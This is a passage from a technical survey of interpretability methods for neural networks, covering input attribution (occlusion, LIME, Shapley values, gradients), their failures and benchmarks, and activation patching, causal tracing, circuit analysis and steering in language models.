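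The illusion affected directions as well as single neurons, so being a direction does not protect a sparse autoencoder feature from it. It is also a concrete example of what the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues allow in principle, that similar evidence at the top of the range can accompany very different behaviour below it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a proposed label on several datasets. These tests can expose a wrong label, though a label that passes them all can still be wrong about other kinds of text.

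## Changing the input and watching the output

Changing the input and measuring the output gives direct evidence of how the output depends on the input, without examining individual units. A label for a unit, by contrast, doesn't show whether the unit affects the output. Most versions of this method need no access to the network's internals, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

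### Scoring the parts of an input

Most procedures give every part of the input (a pixel, a patch or a word) a score for its importance. The simplest is occlusion, in which the researcher deletes or covers one part at a time. If f(x) is an output of interest, such as the network's score for "dog", then

occlusion score of part i = f(x) − f(x without part i)

If covering the snout lowers the score for "dog" from 9 to 4, the snout gets 5.

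LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes many random combinations of parts instead. It records each altered copy as a list z, with a 1 for every part it kept and a 0 for every part it deleted, and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs:

g(z) = c + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + …

The fit minimises

sum over copies of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights w1, w2 and so on are the scores.

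Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with every part deleted and restore the parts one by one. The rise in the output when part i returns depends on which parts are already there, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

φ_i = average over orders of [f(parts before i, plus i) − f(parts before i)]

The values always add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output with everything deleted. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of parts, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates the average.

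A researcher can also make the changes smaller and smaller. In the limit, the change in the output divided by the change in the input is the gradient:

∂f/∂x_i = limit of [f(x with x_i raised by ε) − f(x)] / ε as ε shrinks to 0

A picture of these numbers, one per pixel, is a saliency map. Programs usually compute it with a single backward pass through the network, which does require the weights. One weakness is saturation, where the gradient is zero because the output has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input b, such as a black image, to x:

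IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i between b and x

### Two inputs, either of which is enough

The function OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1), deleting either input by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each input a score of 0. Shapley values start with both inputs deleted and average each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be restored. In either order, the first input restored raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input gets a score of one half.

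The gradient needs a version of OR that is also defined between 0 and 1, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). All the scores on (1, 1) are then:

| Procedure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME without a penalty, all four copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME without a penalty, the copy with both inputs deleted weighted one tenth as much as the others | 0.15 | 0.15 |

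Different importance scores for the same input can all be correct. Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. If she wants to know whether she would still get the loan without the guarantor, the right score for the guarantor is 0. If the bank wants to divide the credit for the decision between the two facts, it is reasonable to give each its Shapley value of one half. That value doesn't mean that losing her guarantor would halve her chances. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ambiguity in image models, where two repeated features may each be sufficient for the output. "Importance" therefore has no definite meaning until the change and its starting point are specified.

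### When the network reacts to the mask

In the OR example, deleting an input meant setting it to 0, a value it could normally take. Photographs have no equivalent value for a deleted region, so programs paint the region black or grey, or blur it. The network then receives an image unlike those it was trained on, and its output may change because of the missing content or because of the paint or blur.

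In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, on them. The masking shifted its predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on whether the mask covered the most relevant patches, the least relevant ones or a random selection. Once a quarter of an image was black, most predictions had little relation to the image's content.

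Scores computed from these predictions are unreliable too. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight mask colours. The regions it ranked highest under one colour matched those under another hardly more than random regions would. Masking the top-ranked regions changed the predictions no faster than masking random ones.

They found a better way to delete parts of an image for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches. The researcher can leave out some patches without choosing a replacement colour. The transformer then mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one, and LIME's rankings clearly beat random rankings. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches missing also reduced the problem, but the researcher is then explaining a different network.

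Words are easy to delete from text, but the result may not be ordinary English, as when "film" is deleted from "a very good film". Many programs insert a placeholder instead. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied how such placeholders affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, as it answered medical questions. They also studied classifiers for medical images and tables of patient data. One image classifier labelled a brain scan as showing a tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view.

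Their remedy leaves the model as it is and corrects its output scores z with a linear formula:

corrected scores = W·z + b

The correction uses the W and b that make the prediction on a masked input match the prediction on the intact one as often as possible. It reduced the bias in all three kinds of data, and on brain scans it improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP. It takes little compute and works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, provided the interface returns the scores. However, the explanation then describes the corrected model rather than the original. The fit also treats the intact prediction as the right answer for every masked input, even when the mask covers what the model was relying on.

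### Removing pixels and retraining

Masking also distorts the usual test of an importance score, which is to delete the top-ranked pixels and check how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a classifier and score every pixel of every training and test image.
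2. Replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall for a random ranking. A better ranking should cause a larger fall.

The case for retraining rests on a comparison by Hooker and colleagues. ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet images correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and accuracy dropped mostly because the altered images were unfamiliar to the original network.

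They tested 18 scoring methods on three image datasets, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. These three methods also did no better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

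A good method can still fail this test. The small invented network described earlier uses only x1, although x1 and x2 always agree, so a correct map ranks x1 first. When the researcher removes x1, the new network learns to use x2 and accuracy doesn't change, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy is removed, and they recommend looking for sudden drops as more pixels are removed. This helps detect redundancy, but the test still measures how much the removed pixels would help a new network, which may differ from how much the original network used them.

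The shape of the deleted region also affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished importance maps without using the network or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple smoothing filter improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, had the same weakness.

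Song and colleagues trace the effect to contiguous deletions, which destroy more of an image's structure than scattered ones. On a dataset of bird photographs, deleting half of each image as scattered random pixels left a retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, whereas deleting one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28 per cent. An earlier hint of this came from another group's paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), in which smoothing the maps of a new method was enough to bring its score level with the best competitors.

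This finding weakens the original evidence for the two successful methods more than the evidence against plain gradients. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that those two methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of the deletions. The failure of plain gradients is harder to explain this way, because the random ranking that matched or beat them also deleted scattered pixels.

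### Saliency maps of a random network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the weaker requirement that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

The first check replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. The checks used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

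Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after random weights had replaced several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input, which carries the input's structure into the map. On a black background, for example, every score is 0 whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

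*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. The interpretation of the first check is more disputed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a method scores better the more noise it adds, and that a map of pure noise passes with an excellent score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common.

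They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the lake should get a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In networks such as ResNet, connections that skip a layer carry information past the random weights, so the output itself may change little. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the check, beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the top-ranked regions and measured the effect on the prediction.

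Their argument is convincing against using the check to rank methods by how much their maps change. It is a weaker defence of a method whose maps stay the same after every weight has been randomised, because the network then retains nothing it learned. Guided Backpropagation may well highlight regions that matter to the network, because edges often matter, but an analyst cannot use it to find out whether this particular network has learned something unusual.

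Researchers still run the check with such reservations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the first as a complementary diagnostic, and reports that one method's maps stayed almost identical when the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier were randomised. By Binder and colleagues' argument, that result alone does not show that the method is faulty.

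### What a complete set of scores cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

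A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Take a baseline of 0, an input x = 1, and the functions

- fA(x) = ReLU(x)
- fB(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

fA and fB are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But near x = 1, raising x increases fA and lowers fB. If the output is an applicant's chance of getting a loan, the applicant would improve it by raising x under fA but by lowering x under fB, even though the explanation is the same.

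The theorem generalises this. Choose any input, any feature and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains one model with each response, and both models have the same score. Networks built from ReLU units are rich enough when they are reasonably large; linear models are not. It follows that for any rule that uses only the scores to decide between the two responses,

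specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a response that is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly reporting that it is absent. Flipping a coin gives one half for each.

To test the methods on realistic networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these answers by varying each feature up and down by a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

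The image result is limited because its features were single pixels, and a map can be wrong about individual pixels while still pointing to the right region. The theorem covers only predictions about changes near the input. It does not refute Shapley values as a way of dividing up the total difference from the baseline, which is what they were designed for. In the OR example, assigning one half to each input is a fair division, but it is a mistake to use those values to predict how the output will change when an input changes.

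Scoring groups of features may avoid some of these problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and also gives a positive result for methods that score whole groups. OR shows why groups can help. When both inputs are 1, deleting them together lowers the output by 1, while deleting either one alone doesn't change it.

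Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether the output depends on one feature, for instance, they try n random values within a distance δ of the current one. If the output cannot change faster than a rate L, and the smallest change worth detecting is ε, the probability of detecting a dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))^n

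With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give about 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features may act together, reaching an estimated 20,000 or so for ten features.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

A minimal pair consists of two natural inputs that differ in one respect, and the measurement is simply

effect = f(first input) − f(second input)

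To test whether a language model uses the subject's number to choose a verb, a researcher can compare "The key to the cabinets" with "The keys to the cabinets" and measure how much the model prefers "are" to "is" after each. The phrases differ only in "key" and "keys", so if the preference changes, the output depends on that difference. Both are ordinary phrases, so there is no mask for the model to react to. Researchers repeat the comparison with many nouns, because the two words in a pair may also differ in some unintended way, such as how common they are. The same pairs can later supply the activations for patching experiments.

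Photographs that differ in only one respect are hard to find, so *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) used a computer-generated scene in which the user can separately change an object's texture, shape, lighting or background. When the texture was removed from a model of a dog, a standard Inception-V1 classified it as a piggy bank, while a version trained to resist adversarial examples classified it as a Siberian husky. This suggests that the standard network relied more on texture to classify this dog. The experiment changes only the texture, but a perfectly smooth dog is outside the range of ordinary inputs, unlike "keys" and "key".

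Natural pairs therefore provide the strongest evidence available from changing inputs. They show how the model behaves on inputs it might receive in use, and the result holds however the model works internally. They may also be harder to cheat. Sridhar and colleagues note that someone could hide a model's use of race or gender by designing it to exploit its unusual behaviour on masked inputs. A pair of ordinary job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender contains no mask to exploit. However, a researcher has to think of the relevant difference first, whereas a saliency map may highlight something nobody suspected.

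### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Even a complete record of how the output depends on the input does not determine how the network computes it. Here are two small networks for OR:

- Network A: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- Network B: y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Networks A and B give the same output for all four inputs made of zeros and ones, so occlusion, Shapley values and minimal pairs give identical results for both. Network A has one unit, which is active only when both inputs are 0 and then cancels the constant 1 in the output. Network B has one unit that passes on x1 and another that passes on x2 only if x1 is 0.

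Inputs between 0 and 1 would distinguish the networks, since (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 in network A and 0.5 in network B. But words have no intermediate values, and some internal differences do not affect the output for any input. For example, doubling the weights and the constant that feed a ReLU unit, and halving the weight on its output, doubles its activation but leaves the network's function the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses weight changes that preserve the function to test whether gradient-based decisions, such as which weights to remove, also stay the same.

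Sietzen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and included the activations of hidden units in their tool, because inputs and outputs show how a model responds to a change but not why. In network B, on the input (1, 1), the first unit produces the whole output. Deleting x1 hides this because the second unit becomes active and keeps the output at 1. Ablating the first unit while leaving both inputs in place reveals it, because x1 still keeps the second unit inactive and the output falls from 1 to 0. In network A, ablating the only unit on the same input changes nothing.

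## Changing activations and watching the output

No experiment on inputs of zeros and ones could distinguish the two OR networks, but ablating a single unit did. This advantage is much of the case for editing activations. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* that methods for finding information in a network's activations can show only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. They add in a longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), that a probe may pick up a property that is present by coincidence, or may itself have learned what it appears to find. Purely behavioural tests have the opposite weakness, since they show what a network outputs but not how it computes that output, as with the two OR networks.

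Editing activations can also separate the routes between input and output. Changing an input word changes everything that depends on it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore developed a method, described in *Interpretability in the Wild*, that changes what travels along one route and leaves the others unchanged.

Another argument is that an attempt to control the model can fail, so success counts as evidence. Labarta and colleagues relied on this when they switched off the component they suspected of causing the melanoma error. Wang and colleagues follow Räuker and colleagues' earlier suggestion that researchers should judge what they have learned partly by using it. Success is weaker evidence if it was likely anyway. For example, if a random vector of the same size changes the behaviour just as much, success with the chosen vector is poor evidence about that vector.

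### How much of an effect passes through a component

Vig and colleagues took causal mediation analysis from research on medical and other treatments. A drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may affect the illness too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. (An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block, each of which moves information between positions in its own pattern.) Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of conditions, while doctors can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

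One of their examples measures gender bias with the ratio

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model (an OpenAI language model from 2019) gave "he" 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y was about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For a mediator z, the two partial effects are:

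- indirect effect = y("nurse", with z set to its value on "man") / y("nurse") − 1
- direct effect = y("man", with z held at its value on "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending. In GPT-2 small, editing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as editing all of them. The first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. This concentration came from training, since a copy of the model with random weights didn't have it.

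This is good evidence that a few heads mediate much of the pronoun's effect in these sentences. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling others. The result does not show what the ten heads compute. Where the effects are largest also depends on the kind of component edited. When Vig and colleagues edited neurons instead of heads, using 2,873 sentences about professions, the largest effects were in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word before the first layer) and the first hidden layer.

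### What to put in place of an activation

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a component's activation h is 10 on half the inputs and 12 on the rest, and a later unit computes y = ReLU(h − 9). On an input where h is 12, y is 3. The three common ablations give different results:

| Ablation | New value of h | New y | Fall in y | What the edit removes |
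|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | The whole activation, including the part that never varies |
| Mean | 11 | 2 | 1 | The difference from the average |
| Resample, using an input where h is 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | The difference between two particular inputs |

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as if it were a constant. Mean ablation preserves this average, but its result depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. Their study used sentences that all repeat a name. Averaging over these sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, because it is the same in every one, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

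Resampling lets the researcher choose which information to remove. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations also encode that the text is in English and states a fact about a place, and setting them to zero may remove this information along with the landmark. Replacing them with activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using activations from an Italian translation changes only the language.

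### Patching from one run into another

Activation patching turns this idea into a procedure with three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as follows:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The answer is "Rome".
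3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

A convenient measure is the logit difference, LD. A logit is the score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised patching score is

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

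If LD is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap in LD between the corrupted and clean runs. The score isn't the component's share of the computation, because if the same information passes through ten components in a row, patching any one of them may give a score of 1.

The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They use a component C that combines two others, A and B, to show that these are different questions. Let A and B both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

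| How C depends on A and B | Clean A patched into the corrupted run | Corrupted A patched into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises to 1 | C stays at 1 |

Noising misses A in the OR circuit because B is still intact, and occlusion gives each input of an OR function a score of 0 for the same reason. Denoising misses A in the AND circuit because B is still corrupted, even though A carries information that the model needs. The AND circuit is therefore a counterexample to a claim in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts. The paper states that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

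Even a successful denoising patch can leave most of a circuit undiscovered. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron activates on the combination and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its activation in the clean run already reflects the earlier steps.

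The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses components that make the model answer with a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Patching therefore supports claims about which components mediate the effect of a particular difference between inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda caution against extending these claims beyond the prompts tested.

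### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to look for where a language model recalls facts. Their version, causal tracing, needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", until the model could no longer reliably answer "Seattle". They then restored internal states one at a time.

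In tests on 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the subject's last token, raised that probability by 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

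To test which components carry the information, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer affected the answer, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have a comparable effect. This supports the mediation claim that information about the subject passes through feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Their explanation, that these blocks look up stored properties of the subject, is a mechanism claim and needs other evidence. They tested it by editing the weights but, as described earlier, tracing results are a poor guide to where such edits succeed.

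The sharp localisation depends partly on the method. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across their settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with replacement. They also found that restoring several neighbouring feed-forward layers together, as the original study had done, made the peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. They do not conclude that the original result was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Still, the finding that middle layers contribute is more secure than the idea that the fact is in one narrow place.

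### A circuit for choosing a name

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another. Suppose a affects c in one of two ways:

- Only through b: b = a and c = 2·b
- Both directly and through b: b = a and c = a + b

Raising a from 0 to 1 raises c by 2 in both cases. A path patch computes c from the new value of a and the old value of b, so c does not change in the first case and rises by 1 in the second.

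Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model preferred the correct name ("Mary") to the repeated one ("John") 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They started from the output and worked backwards, replacing activations with those from sentences about three unrelated people:

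1. They looked for heads that affect the output directly. Three "name mover" heads raised the logit difference most. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. In a test of copying, the input name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.
2. They looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend. Four heads steer them away from "John". When Wang and colleagues patched this path, the name movers paid more attention to "John".
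3. They looked for the source of that signal. It comes from heads that detect the repetition, and it consists mostly of the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching these heads from sentences with a different position had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the four heads in step 2, while a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent.

The heads therefore work together to find the names, exclude the repeated one, and output the other. The full circuit contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside it, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, which they report as 87 per cent of the model's performance.

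That figure isn't enough to identify the right circuit, because a simpler circuit with fewer heads did about equally well. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checks whether performance falls equally in both. The circuit passed for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. One difficulty is that other heads can take over when the name movers are ablated.

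Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake on ordinary text. If the model relies on repetition, repeating the correct name should make it choose the wrong one. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not explain the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

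The study supports mediation claims about individual heads. Separate experiments tested separate steps, so it also supports a partial mechanism claim about how the heads work together. That claim leaves out the feed-forward blocks. The model needed the first of these blocks to do the task. It could still do the task without any one of the later blocks, but not without all of them at once.

Zhang and Nanda compared ways of patching on the same task. On clean sentences, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Adding noise to the embedding of the repeated name split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the four heads from step 2 gave a normalised score of 1.04 when the corrupted prompt contained a replacement name, but only 0.49 when it contained noise. This suggests that noise removes the relevant information and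 also disrupts how the heads normally work.

Zhang and Nanda found another problem with measuring effects by the probability of the correct name. Two heads in this circuit work against the correct answer, so restoring them should lower that probability. But it was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run and could hardly fall further, so this measure missed one of the two heads, which the logit difference detected. They recommend using real replacement words and the logit difference, and suggest trying several choices of which word to replace. Replacing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, whereas replacing the earlier names found all three with almost every method.

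### Testing an algorithm inside a network

Patching can also test a complete hypothesis about how a network solves a task. The researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate variables and proposes which activations correspond to each one. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activations for a variable with those from a run on a source input. The algorithm, with the same swap, predicts the network's output, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

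Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network for AND. Its two hidden units are

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. The network is right on all four inputs. A simple hypothesis is that h1 stores the first input and h2 stores the second. To test it, take the base input (0, 1), for which h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94, and replace h1 with its value on the source input (1, 1), which is 0.60. If h1 stored the first input, both stored values would now be "true", and so would the output. But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

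The two inputs are nevertheless stored separately, along directions that don't coincide with the units. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first rotated value and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation automatically. In the compact form that Grant and colleagues use, the edited activation is

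h_new = R⁻¹ · [(I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source]

Here R rotates the activations, D selects the rotated coordinates that stand for the variable, I is the identity matrix (so I − D selects all the others), and R⁻¹ rotates back. Training adjusts R and leaves the network's weights alone. It minimises

L = − average of log p(output the algorithm predicts | base input, h_new)

The search thus chooses R to make the swaps succeed, so the accuracy has to come from pairs that it has not used.

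Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy in two experiments. In the first, a network decided whether two pairs of objects were alike in that both or neither contained equal objects. DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal". In the second, a model decided whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the directions DAS found in this model held the identities of the two words, although they had seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second. The equality directions in the first network could not be split into the identities of the objects.

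A perfect score therefore supports the mediation claim that the chosen directions affect the output as the algorithm predicts. It gives weaker support to a mechanism claim, because the model may not yet have computed the variable named in the algorithm. The strength of the evidence also depends on which maps the search allows. A rotation is much more restricted than a general nonlinear map, and Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could align any algorithm with a network.

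In the original DAS, the researcher also has to find by hand how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask, which gives each coordinate a value between 0 and 1. This made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

### Adding a vector

Steering usually starts from two prompts that differ in the property the researcher wants to change. The difference between their activations at some layer gives a vector, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations in later runs:

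v = h(prompt with the property) − h(prompt without it)

h_new = h + c·v

The number c sets the strength of the change, and a negative c reverses its direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for language models as activation addition. In one example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" in GPT-2 XL and added five times the difference while the model continued "I hate you because". The model then called the other person beautiful. The method requires no training and only a few runs of the model. Many researchers now average the difference over a large number of prompt pairs, so accidental features of any one pair matter less.

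The experiment shows that this vector can control the model's output, since the later layers turn it into affectionate text, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it to write affectionately. Researchers have also steered a game-playing agent by changing its activations.

Steering doesn't have to use a difference of prompts. Labarta and colleagues change the strength of a single sparse autoencoder feature in an image model:

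a_new = a·(1 + m), with m between −1 and 1

Setting m to −1 turns the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles its strength. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers were interviewed while they tried to find out why the model misclassified certain images. In one task, text on the image misled the model, and in another, a person's gender influenced which job the model assigned. The participants first saw only attribution scores and could then edit the features as well.

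Once they could edit, all eight participants moved from inspecting scores to testing hypotheses, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded. Every participant saw attribution scores before editing, so practice may explain part of the change. All eight corrected both errors, including some who had not identified the cause or the responsible feature. An edit that fixes an output can therefore be sound evidence of control without showing that the person who made it understands the mechanism. Participants worried about side effects and about whether a correction for one image would work for others.

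### Interventions on larger models

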